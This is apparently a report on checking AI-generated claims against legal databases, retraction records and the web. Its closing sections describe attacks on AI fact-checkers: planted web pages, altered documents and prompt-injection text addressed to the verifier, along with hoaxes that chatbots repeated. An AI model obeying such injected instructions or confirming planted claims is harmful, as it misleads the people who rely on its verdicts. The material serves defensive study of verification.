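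Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had claimed more broadly that its checks ensured answers "grounded in good law". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported that the company responded to the study by citing an accuracy of about 90% in internal tests based on how customers use the product. Outsiders cannot examine those tests, but both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, including points on which courts disagree and rules that had recently changed. They did not present their rates as an estimate for everyday use.

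### Newer tests without the market leaders

In July 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms, one of which it later dropped as faulty, to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to lawyers working without generative AI. *VLAIR* (2025) reports accuracy of 78% to 81% for the specialised tools and 80% for ChatGPT. On an overall score that also counted sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The specialised tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality, but ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searches the open web.

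These results cannot show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. Vals AI tests only vendors that agree to take part and lets them withdraw before publication, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals AI also told each tool which jurisdiction to search, which removed one common source of error, and did not count unsupported citations separately.

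For the largest vendors there are only individual reports, which show that errors still occur but not how often. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases for principles the cases do not contain. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel.

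### Asking a model whether the case supports the claim

A gate that tests support needs a verifier that can read cases. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested language models in this role. He took real citations and either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number within the same case. Each model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether the citation supported the claim. Some of the results for court opinions were:

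| Model | Valid citations flagged | Wrong page caught | Case from the same opinion caught | Unrelated case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 13.1% | 59.8% | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 56.3% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 44.3% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% | 36.5% | 81.2% | 99.2% |

How much such a gate helps depends on *b*/*a*, the rate at which it passes false claims divided by the rate at which it passes true ones. For GPT-5.4, this ratio is 0.002/0.869 when the cited case is unrelated, so the gate reduces the odds of an error by a factor of about 400. When only the page is wrong, the ratio is 0.402/0.869, and the reduction is by a factor of about two.

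A wrong page is often a smaller fault than a wrong case, because another page may support the claim. Some of the altered pages may also have supported it, since legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels for court opinions only 88% of the time. But the models usually missed errors because they accepted a page on the same topic, and they could miss a misreported holding like the one in *Doo* for the same reason. Telling the models to verify that the cited page supported the claim raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also flagged more valid citations.

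Access to a database helps models find errors in legal briefs. Liu and colleagues planted errors in briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools. It found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, but only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, was right in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors, against 84% for GPT-5. Page numbers were hard to check partly because they come from commercial publishers, and a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

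A verifier also has to recognise when none of the available cases fits. Demir took 5,314 multiple-choice questions, each with a passage from a court opinion and five possible holdings for the case the passage cites. He replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of them, and added the option "none of these" to every question. Six generative models, mostly small and cheap ones, picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Jev, a *decision model* that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also chose "none" in 26% of the questions that did contain the right holding, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%. Its better score on the altered questions therefore comes partly from choosing "none" more often overall.

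Even a correct reading of the source may not show whether it supports the advice. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, describe a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer of yes can cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the appeal rules, which gives 30 days, but the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who believed the answer might give up on day 31 with a month left. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore define support as a relation between the claim, the authority and the legal context, which includes the place, date and stage of the case. A verifier that receives only the sentence and its citation cannot test that relation.

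### Two opinions that contained a model's errors

All these checks assume that the opinion in the database is reliable. On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion that allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to go ahead. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the errors that the company's lawyer listed for the court on 22 July. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases, in which judges had dismissed the claims. For example, it cited *Dang v. Amarin* as applying a doctrine that lets courts presume executives know about their company's core products, but the *Dang* court had rejected the shareholders' arguments under that doctrine. The opinion also credited other decisions with quotations they do not contain, such as "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive",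 and attributed two invented statements to the defendants.

Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July. By then, shareholders suing Outlook Therapeutics had cited it in another court to argue that their own case should proceed, and they stopped relying on it after defence lawyers pointed out the errors, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (2025).

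Also on 23 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew and replaced an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in education. The ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the original order referred to parties and allegations that were not in the lawsuit, nonexistent declarations by four people, and words that do not appear in the law. Wingate at first attributed the problems to "clerical errors".

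In October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to them, both judges explained what had happened. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. According to their letters, an early draft in each case went onto the public record before the usual review. Neals had already issued a new opinion on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the case.

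### When the model and the reference share an error

Suppose an AI system had drafted a brief in early July 2025 saying that *Dang* applied the core-products doctrine, and had cited the CorMedix opinion as proof. A verifier would have found a real opinion by a federal judge that said this, and would have confirmed a false claim despite looking up the right document and reading it correctly. A search of the whole database for the invented quotation about insider trading would also have found a match, in the CorMedix opinion.

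The remedy is to check a statement about *Dang* against the *Dang* opinion itself. This works for quotations and for reports of what other courts decided, but not when a judge states a legal rule in the opinion's own words. An opinion can make law as well as report it, so there may be no earlier document to check the rule against. Rulings by a district judge such as Neals do not bind other courts but can persuade them, which is why the shareholders in the Outlook case cited one.

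Agreement between a model and a reference is good evidence only if the two tend to make different mistakes. If they agree, the probability that both are wrong is

$$\frac{P(\text{same error})}{P(\text{same error}) + P(\text{both right})}$$

Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of claims and the reference about 1%. If their errors are unrelated, and they give the same wrong answer in one of every ten cases where both are wrong, the chance of a shared error is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005. Both are right about 94% of the time, so roughly one agreed claim in 19,000 is false. If instead a similar model wrote the faulty entries, and the model under test repeats 80% of those errors, the chance of a shared error rises to 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and about one agreed claim in 120 is false. The model and the reference are each as accurate as before, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that a claim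 is true.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. The five models in Churilov's study all invented the same 104 package names, and on one of Demir's altered questions all six generative models picked the same wrong holding. Demir also tested accepting the best generative model's answer only when a decision model agreed, which halved the number of wrong citations. The number should have fallen much further if the errors had been unrelated, because the two models would seldom have chosen the same wrong holding out of five.

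A court's own safeguards can have this weakness. Both judges disclosed that their chambers check citations with software that includes AI, though they said law clerks review its output. Judges can also adopt errors from the parties, who sometimes draft a proposed order for the judge to sign. Taranukhin and Shwartz mention proposed orders among the documents in which AI errors have appeared.

Nobody knows how many published opinions contain such errors. In New Jersey and Mississippi, the losing side's lawyers had a strong reason to read the ruling closely. An error in an opinion that nobody wants to challenge, or in a case where the losing side has no lawyer, could remain in the databases for years.

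### Warning flags and withdrawn opinions

Commercial databases mark cases according to how later courts have treated them. Lexis uses symbols called Shepard's signals, and Westlaw's KeyCite puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. A gate that checks these markings can catch a citation to a decision that a higher court has overruled. But a case usually decides several points, so a gate that blocked every red-flagged case would also reject citations to the points that still stand. Free collections such as CourtListener have no such markings, as Liu and colleagues note, so a verifier that relies on them could confirm an overruled case without warning.

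The markings also fail to flag overruled law when the cited case is itself still valid. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, and it gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* rather than *Casey*. *Reynolds* describes the old test, but no court had overturned it, so Lexis displayed a positive signal beside it. To catch this error, a verifier would have to check the status of both the rule and the cited case.

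In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first and then left out citations to red-flagged cases. If so, omitting the citations removed the reader's best way to discover the error and left the false statement in place. A gate that rejects a citation should also remove or recheck the claim that depends on it.

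When a judge withdraws an opinion, a flag has no later ruling to point to. The record of the CorMedix case now has a reference to the withdrawal order where the opinion used to be, as Grassley (2025) describes in his letter to Neals. A live lookup of that entry would show the withdrawal, but a snapshot from early July would still contain the opinion. The court record also contains other copies. CorMedix's lawyer had attached the opinion to the letter about its errors, and the Mississippi order is an exhibit to a later motion. A search that covers attachments could find either text without a notice that the judge had withdrawn it.

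Both judges said they had removed the texts so that nobody would rely on them. Mississippi's attorney general wanted the original order back on the record beside the corrected one, because newspapers had already quoted the faulty passages and readers could no longer compare the two. It would probably be best for verifiers if the withdrawn text stayed available under a prominent warning, with a list of the errors. Wingate wrote that no policy required a notation on a corrected opinion. A footnote in the new CorMedix opinion describes the old one as a preliminary draft issued inadvertently, but does not list its errors.

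Courts have also tried to stop errors before publication. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Read narrowly, the rule could still allow a brief that cited *Doo* for the opposite of its holding. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. If someone reads them, the printed cases should expose mistakes like those in the CorMedix opinion, but they would not have exposed the main errors in Wingate's own order, which concerned the parties, the evidence and the wording of a statute. Those have to be checked against the case file and the statute.

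## Research findings checked against records that are later retracted

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports that journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023. A *retraction* is a notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The paper normally stays online with the notice attached, so a gate for research findings has to check a paper's current status as well as its existence and contents. The status can also change after the check. If the verifier misses the change, the result is *staleness*, a mismatch between its reference and the current facts.

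### From publication to the verifier's copy

On 17 April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", by three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They estimated that climate change would reduce incomes by 19% within 26 years and cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. If an AI system had cited the paper for the 19%, a pre-release check would have found a real article in a leading journal that gave that figure.

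The first published critique, which appeared in *Nature* on 6 August 2025, identified anomalies in the paper's data for Uzbekistan. The paper estimated a 62% loss of world output for 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. When the critics left out Uzbekistan, the estimate came close to the earlier ones. A week later Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, argued that the paper greatly understated its uncertainty and that its results were not statistically significant. The researchers revised their data and methods, but *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. By then it had 168 citations, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that tracks retractions.

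The paper was retracted 595 days after publication and 119 days after the first published critique. In a hostile commentary, *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, Pielke (2025) asserts that *Nature* had known of the flaws for more than 18 months. If so, the journal learned of them within about seven weeks of publication.

This delay is fairly typical. The median at Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, is 643 days, but Oppenlaender found large differences between publishers:

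| Publisher | Retractions, 1997 to early 2026 | Median days from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 |

*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) gives an average delay before retraction of 918 days for 15,461 retracted articles, ranging from one day to almost 12 years. Such figures probably understate the delay for recent papers, because they leave out faulty papers that no journal has retracted yet.

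The notice then has to reach an index. Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's guide to the data, *Retraction Watch*, staff collect notices from publishers' websites and other sources and update the file every working day. Publishers never reported many of these retractions to Crossref. The database had more than 64,000 retractions by May 2026.

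A program can query the data online or download the whole file, but the results can differ. The online service combines reports from publishers with those from Retraction Watch and labels the source of each. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, describes a paper that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero still showed no warning at the end of March 2026, and the user who wrote the post suspected that it checked only the Retraction Watch file. A live query can also return old data. On 29 May 2026, Crossref's service was late in passing on Retraction Watch's updates, according to Pingoru's *Crossref incident* (2026). A verifier would have received a normal reply with the newest retractions missing.

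Indexes differ in which papers they list as retracted. Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024), in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science as they stood in April 2023. They found 49,924 papers listed as retracted in at least one of the four, and the indexes conflicted on more than a fifth of these. Crossref and Retraction Watch should match more closely now that Crossref owns Retraction Watch's data.

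Sometimes the publisher's records lag behind the index. PubMed, the main index of medical research, marked eight papers in the journal *Contraception* as retracted after a letter to the editor said they should be. The journal had not retracted them, so PubMed's entries were formally wrong. Retraction Watch's *When PubMed got it right, Elsevier got it wrong* (2025) reports that the journal published the retraction notices on 30 May 2025. By then the papers had been cited 329 times since the letter. For about two decades, a check against the publisher's records would have accepted all eight papers, while PubMed's cataloguing error would have led a check against the index to correctly reject them.

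The last delay occurs when the verifier's own copy of the retraction data is out of date. A company that downloaded the Retraction Watch file on 1 December 2025 and updated it once a year would treat the climate paper as sound until 1 December 2026, even though the retraction notice came out two days after the download.

### The outdated share of a snapshot

Suppose every record in a reference is equally likely to change, at an average rate of *r* a year. A copied record is still current after *s* years with probability e^(−*rs*), so in a copy of that age the outdated share is 1 − e^(−*rs*). If the operator renews the copy every *T* years, its age runs evenly from 0 to *T*, and the average outdated share is

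$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1-e^{-rs}\right)ds \;=\; 1-\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT} \;\approx\; \frac{rT}{2}$$

where the approximation holds when *rT* is small. If 2% of records change each year, yearly renewal leaves about 1% of them outdated on average, and about 2% just before each renewal. Monthly renewal reduces the average to about 0.08%.

Retractions are much rarer than that. The ten publishers in Oppenlaender's study have published about 42.6 million papers since 1997. Even if every paper retracted in 2023 had been theirs, *r* would be only about 0.02%, and yearly renewal would leave roughly one record in 10,000 outdated.

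That figure is reassuring only because the formula ignores the time before the retraction notice. If journals retract papers at a steady rate *r*, after an average delay of *L* years, then about *rL* of all papers are faulty but not yet marked. With *L* at 2.5 years, this is five times the share that a yearly snapshot adds (*r*/2) and sixty times what a monthly one adds. Switching from yearly to monthly renewal would reduce the faulty papers that the verifier accepts by only about 15%, and a live lookup would do hardly any better.

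The formula also counts every record equally, whereas users ask more often about recent and disputed findings. Readers had opened the climate paper more than 300,000 times. Wikipedia gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that English Wikipedia cites 2.2% of retracted health-science papers but only 0.64% of those not retracted. If users of a medical chatbot had the same preference, the outdated share of its answers would be more than three times that of its snapshot. In the physical sciences, the two citation rates were almost equal.

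Retractions also come in batches. The computing society ACM has 354 in the database, and 347 of them date from one quarter of 2021, when it retracted two volumes of conference papers. A copy of the database made just before a mass retraction misses the whole batch, so it makes sense to update the copy both on a schedule and when a publisher announces a mass retraction.

### Models that answer from memory

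A model with no lookup depends on an even older copy, its training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and all had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B correctly identified 29 as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). The models' explanations for these retractions were usually wrong.

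Asking a second model would help little, because the three models mostly missed the same papers. All three missed the same 125 of the 161 papers, while Thelwall calculated that they would have missed 98 in common if their errors were unrelated.

Given titles and abstracts from eight journals, the models called a sound paper retracted only 28 times in almost 49,000 answers. But about one in 900 papers at Oppenlaender's ten publishers is retracted, so at these rates nearly four in five of the models' retraction claims about ordinary papers would be false. Some of the models' false claims included a detailed retraction notice that the model had made up.

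Tools that can search do better, though not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five very recent ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. In the overviews and lists, Microsoft Copilot presented two of the 15 papers without a warning, and SciSpace presented eight. The researchers suggest that the research tools may rely on static databases that are seldom synchronised with PubMed or similar services, but the study could not test this.

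A low count of retracted sources can be misleading. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers largely because it did not find them.

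Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. Once a citation has a DOI, ordinary code can look it up in the retraction data, without asking a model. Labenbacher and colleagues also favour checking the answer after the model has written it, since developers cannot remove a retracted finding from a trained model.

### Wrong from the start, or right when checked

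In 2024, a gate might have confirmed three statements about a paper that *Nature* retracted on 3 December 2025. The first, "The *Nature* paper estimates a 19% loss of income", is still true. The second, "*Nature* has not retracted the paper", was true until the retraction. The third, "Incomes will fall by 19%, as the *Nature* paper shows", never had sound support, because the paper already contained the faulty data when it was published.

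The gate's decision on the second statement was correct, and only people who relied on that statement after the retraction need a correction. Confirming the third statement was a false acceptance, even if the verifier and the index worked perfectly, and the operator should notify everyone who received it. An operator who looks only at the date of the retraction notice would contact too few people.

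A retraction removes the support for a finding but does not show that the finding is false. The climate researchers' revised estimate is a loss of 17%, close to the original, although Schötz says the revision does not resolve the problems he raised. Some retractions concern disputes over authorship or ethics and do not affect the results. The database lists reasons, but 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions have a code meaning that the notice gives little or no information. So a gate should usually stop confirming a retracted finding, but it has no basis for treating the opposite as true.

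Journals also issue warnings that stop short of retraction. For Oppenlaender's ten publishers, the database has 2,293 expressions of concern, which usually mean that an investigation is under way. It also has 98 reinstatements of retracted papers. Abstention seems the right verdict on a paper under investigation. Corrections need more judgement, because some are trivial. *Nature* corrected the climate paper in July 2024 because some percentages had appeared as decimals. A gate that rejected every paper with a notice would have blocked it then, 17 months before its retraction.

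### Correcting answers already released

A check before release cannot correct an answer that has already been released, and there is little theory on how to do so. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed formal methods for fact-checking, meaning methods whose results a second program can check. They coded 121 works, and none formally specifies how to correct a verdict after publication. Their literature search was not exhaustive, so such work may exist under another name. Fact-checking organisations do make corrections, but by hand and under their own published policies.

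Kekatos and colleagues suggest starting from *belief revision*, a branch of logic about how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. The standard theory requires always accepting the new information and giving up as little as possible of the rest. Always accepting new information would be a mistake for a fact-checker, who would have to reverse a verdict whenever anyone objected. A later variant accepts it only if it is credible enough, so a retraction notice might overturn a verdict but an anonymous complaint would not. The theory does not cover the practical steps of a correction, such as keeping old versions and telling readers.

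The simplest remedy is to date the verdict. "Not listed as retracted in the Retraction Watch file of 1 December 2025" stays true even if the paper is retracted later. The date has to be that of the snapshot, because a check made today against last year's copy can miss retractions recorded since. Kekatos and colleagues propose something similar for searches, a guarantee that the system considered every qualifying document in a named set of sources up to a stated time. Dating takes almost no effort, but it leaves readers to repeat the check, and few are likely to do so.

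An expiry time makes the operator responsible instead. Under the constant-rate model, the chance that a record has changed *t* years after the check is 1 − e^(−*rt*), so the verdict should expire after about ε/*r* years to keep that chance below a limit ε. For ε = 1% and *r* = 2%, that is six months. At the rate for retractions it is 50 years, which is too long to be useful because most retractions happen within several years of publication. A short expiry time would catch more retracted papers, but nearly all the expired verdicts would still be correct. Expiry should therefore trigger a new lookup, and the answer should change only if the record has changed.

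A recall notice goes out when a record changes. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, has already used one for the climate paper, on which it had based its estimates of physical climate damage. It first warned users of its scenarios that the paper had been criticized and that the revised version still had to go through peer review. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) issued a formal statement. An accompanying note lists the affected results, including every output of one set of scenarios and all the physical-damage outputs of an economic model called NiGEM, and confirms that the rest of the data is unaffected. The NGFS could identify the affected results because it knew which of its calculations used the paper.

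Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, uses Retraction Watch data to flag retracted trials in its database. According to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*, Cochrane now also uses the data to find its own published reviews that rely on retracted trials.

Retraction notices work less well when no particular person has to act on them. Shi and colleagues traced 845 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia that needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 afterwards with no warning in the text. By October 2024 editors had removed 464 and added a visible warning to 103, but 278, about a third, were unchanged. The median time to repair was 1,344 days, and it ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 in the life sciences. A program called RetractionBot adds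 warnings to the reference lists, and editors repaired flagged citations faster than others. The bot does not change the sentence that relies on the paper, so a person still has to rewrite it.

An AI company could automate more of this by storing the DOI behind each released claim and comparing the stored DOIs with the retraction file every day. When it found a match, it could post a correction in the original conversation. But the correction would not reach text that a user had already pasted into a report, and the company would have to keep records of what it had told each person, which conflicts with deleting conversations for privacy. Each answer could instead link to a page showing the paper's current status. This would avoid both problems, but only if users copied the link along with the text and someone later clicked on it.

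## Factual claims checked against a web that others can write to

Retraction data cover only scholarly papers. Most factual claims in an AI's draft, such as those about politicians, products or illnesses, have no official record to check them against, so a general fact-checker searches the web. The web has far more material than any registry or index, but anyone can add to it at any time.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) describes a typical checker. A language model receives a claim and chooses from four tools: a web search, two searches of scholarly papers, and a code runner for claims that a calculation can settle. It reads the results and can search again, for up to eight rounds. Then it returns a verdict of confirmed, refuted or uncertain, with a confidence score and a label for the kind of source behind the verdict. The model decides how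 much each page counts and when to stop searching, without a formula for combining the evidence.

A checker never reads the whole web, only the few pages or passages that its search returns. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, use a common method of choosing them. A program turns the claim and every stored sentence into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then returns the *k* sentences closest to the claim:

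$$E_k(c) = \underset{s \in C}{\text{top-}k}\; \cos\big(f(c), f(s)\big)$$

Here *c* is the claim, *C* is the collection of sentences, *f* converts text into a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The formula does not measure whether a sentence is true. Commercial search engines also consider a site's reputation, but they too rank pages without checking whether their claims are true.

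The reference is, in effect, whatever the search returns. Someone who wants a false claim confirmed can add pages that the search will find, without changing any trusted record. Like the registration of invented package names, this attack adds an entry instead of changing one, but here the attacker can choose the claim. The planted material can be a small part of the collection. In one collection that Qazi and colleagues used, planted sentences made up 7.4% of the text but as much as 35.2% of what the search returned, because they all concerned the claims under test.

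### Content, ranking and reading

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on systems that check claims against the web. An attack can target a source's content, for example by altering a genuine article, or the search ranking, so that a misleading page appears among the results. It can also target how the verifier reads a source, for example with text that a language model mistakes for instructions (prompt injection).

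These need different defences. Editors can protect the content of their own sites, but the search company controls the ranking, and whoever builds the verifier is responsible for how it reads the pages. Google counts attempts to manipulate its search engine's AI answers as spam, and pages that break its spam rules can lose their place in the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google published this wording on 15 May 2026 to clarify existing rules. The policy helps only when Google notices the attempt.

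A planted page has to succeed at both of the last two stages. If the search returns it with probability *r*, and it then changes the verdict with probability *q*, the attack works with probability *rq*. For example, a page that appears in 10% of searches and changes the verdict in 40% of those succeeds 4% of the time. Laboratory tests often give the verifier the planted text directly, so they measure *q* but provide little evidence about *r*. Real cases are the best evidence that outsiders can get pages retrieved.

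### A made-up disease and a hot dog champion

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, says that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention bixonimania.

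The researchers had made the hoax obvious. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the preprints thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. A verifier that read the full text should have rejected the hoax. But some scientists cited the preprints, evidently without reading them. A paper that cites bixonimania as a real condition contains none of the warnings. The preprint server has since removed both preprints.

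Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, wrote an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a fictitious contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. He also reports finding companies that influence AI answers about health products and personal finance in similar ways.

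Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival page that named her the champion, but the AI tool she was trying to influence still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

Neither experiment involved a release gate. The chatbots were answering questions, and some of their answers about bixonimania may have come from training data instead of a search. Still, a gate that searched the same web would probably have found the same pages. Both hoaxes were also easy to plant because nobody else had written about bixonimania or the South Dakota contest.

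### Kremlin-linked sites and subjects nobody covers

It is harder to show that planting works for subjects many people write about. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

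Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used them to support disinformation. Most of the others described the claims as unverified or linked them to disinformation campaigns, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

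Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers even when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. But their own sample is small. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, so the study is closer to a test of 13 claims than of 416.

The type of question made a large difference. Each question produced 32 answers, which gives these rates:

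| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. They argue that the chatbots cited Pravda because they had little else to cite, and that ordinary users would rarely ask such questions. This is fairly reassuring about everyday use, but the low average offers little protection against an attacker who chooses an obscure claim. Alyukov and colleagues also note that people can create data voids deliberately. For a release gate, it hardly matters whether someone planted a page to influence AI systems or the page was simply the only one on the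 subject.

### One planted document in three

In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how planted documents affect a verifier once it has them. Their benchmark has 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. People checked the correct label for each claim, which is one of six: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. The researchers gave the verifier three documents about each claim, after replacing none, one, two or all three with planted ones.

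They tested two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, with four procedures. Direct asks the model for a single judgement. RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim before judging it, SAFE checks each fact separately, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. Averaged over the eight combinations, the share of exactly correct labels was:

| Kind of planted document | None planted | One of three | Two of three | All three |
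|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents with key facts altered | 51% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Text aimed at a chosen wrong label | 51% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| Invented misleading passages | 51% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Text with instructions to the verifier | 51% | 41% | 33% | 15% |

With all three documents planted, every average is below the 17% expected from picking labels at random. The altered documents did the most damage, probably because everything in them except the decisive facts came from a genuine source.

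The 51% for clean evidence looks poor partly because the scoring is strict, and a verifier that answers "mostly true" when the label is "true" gets no credit. Wang and colleagues also report a score that deducts a quarter of the credit for each step between the answer and the label on the scale from true to false. Even on this more lenient measure, the average falls from 82% with clean evidence to 66%, 55% and 35% as altered documents replace one, two and three of the originals.

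A verifier that resists one kind of attack may be weak against another. STEEL with GPT-5.4 got 54% of labels right with clean evidence, 53% with two documents containing instructions, and 43% with three, while Direct fell from 50% to 8% and then 2%. STEEL's stages can identify text that looks like an instruction, and they keep the raw documents away from the final decision. But altered documents contain no such text, and three of them reduced STEEL's accuracy to 6%.

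SAFE, which checks each fact separately, did worse than Direct in most conditions because it compared every fact with the same contaminated documents. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash with clean evidence, it also used about four times as many tokens as Direct for each correct verdict.

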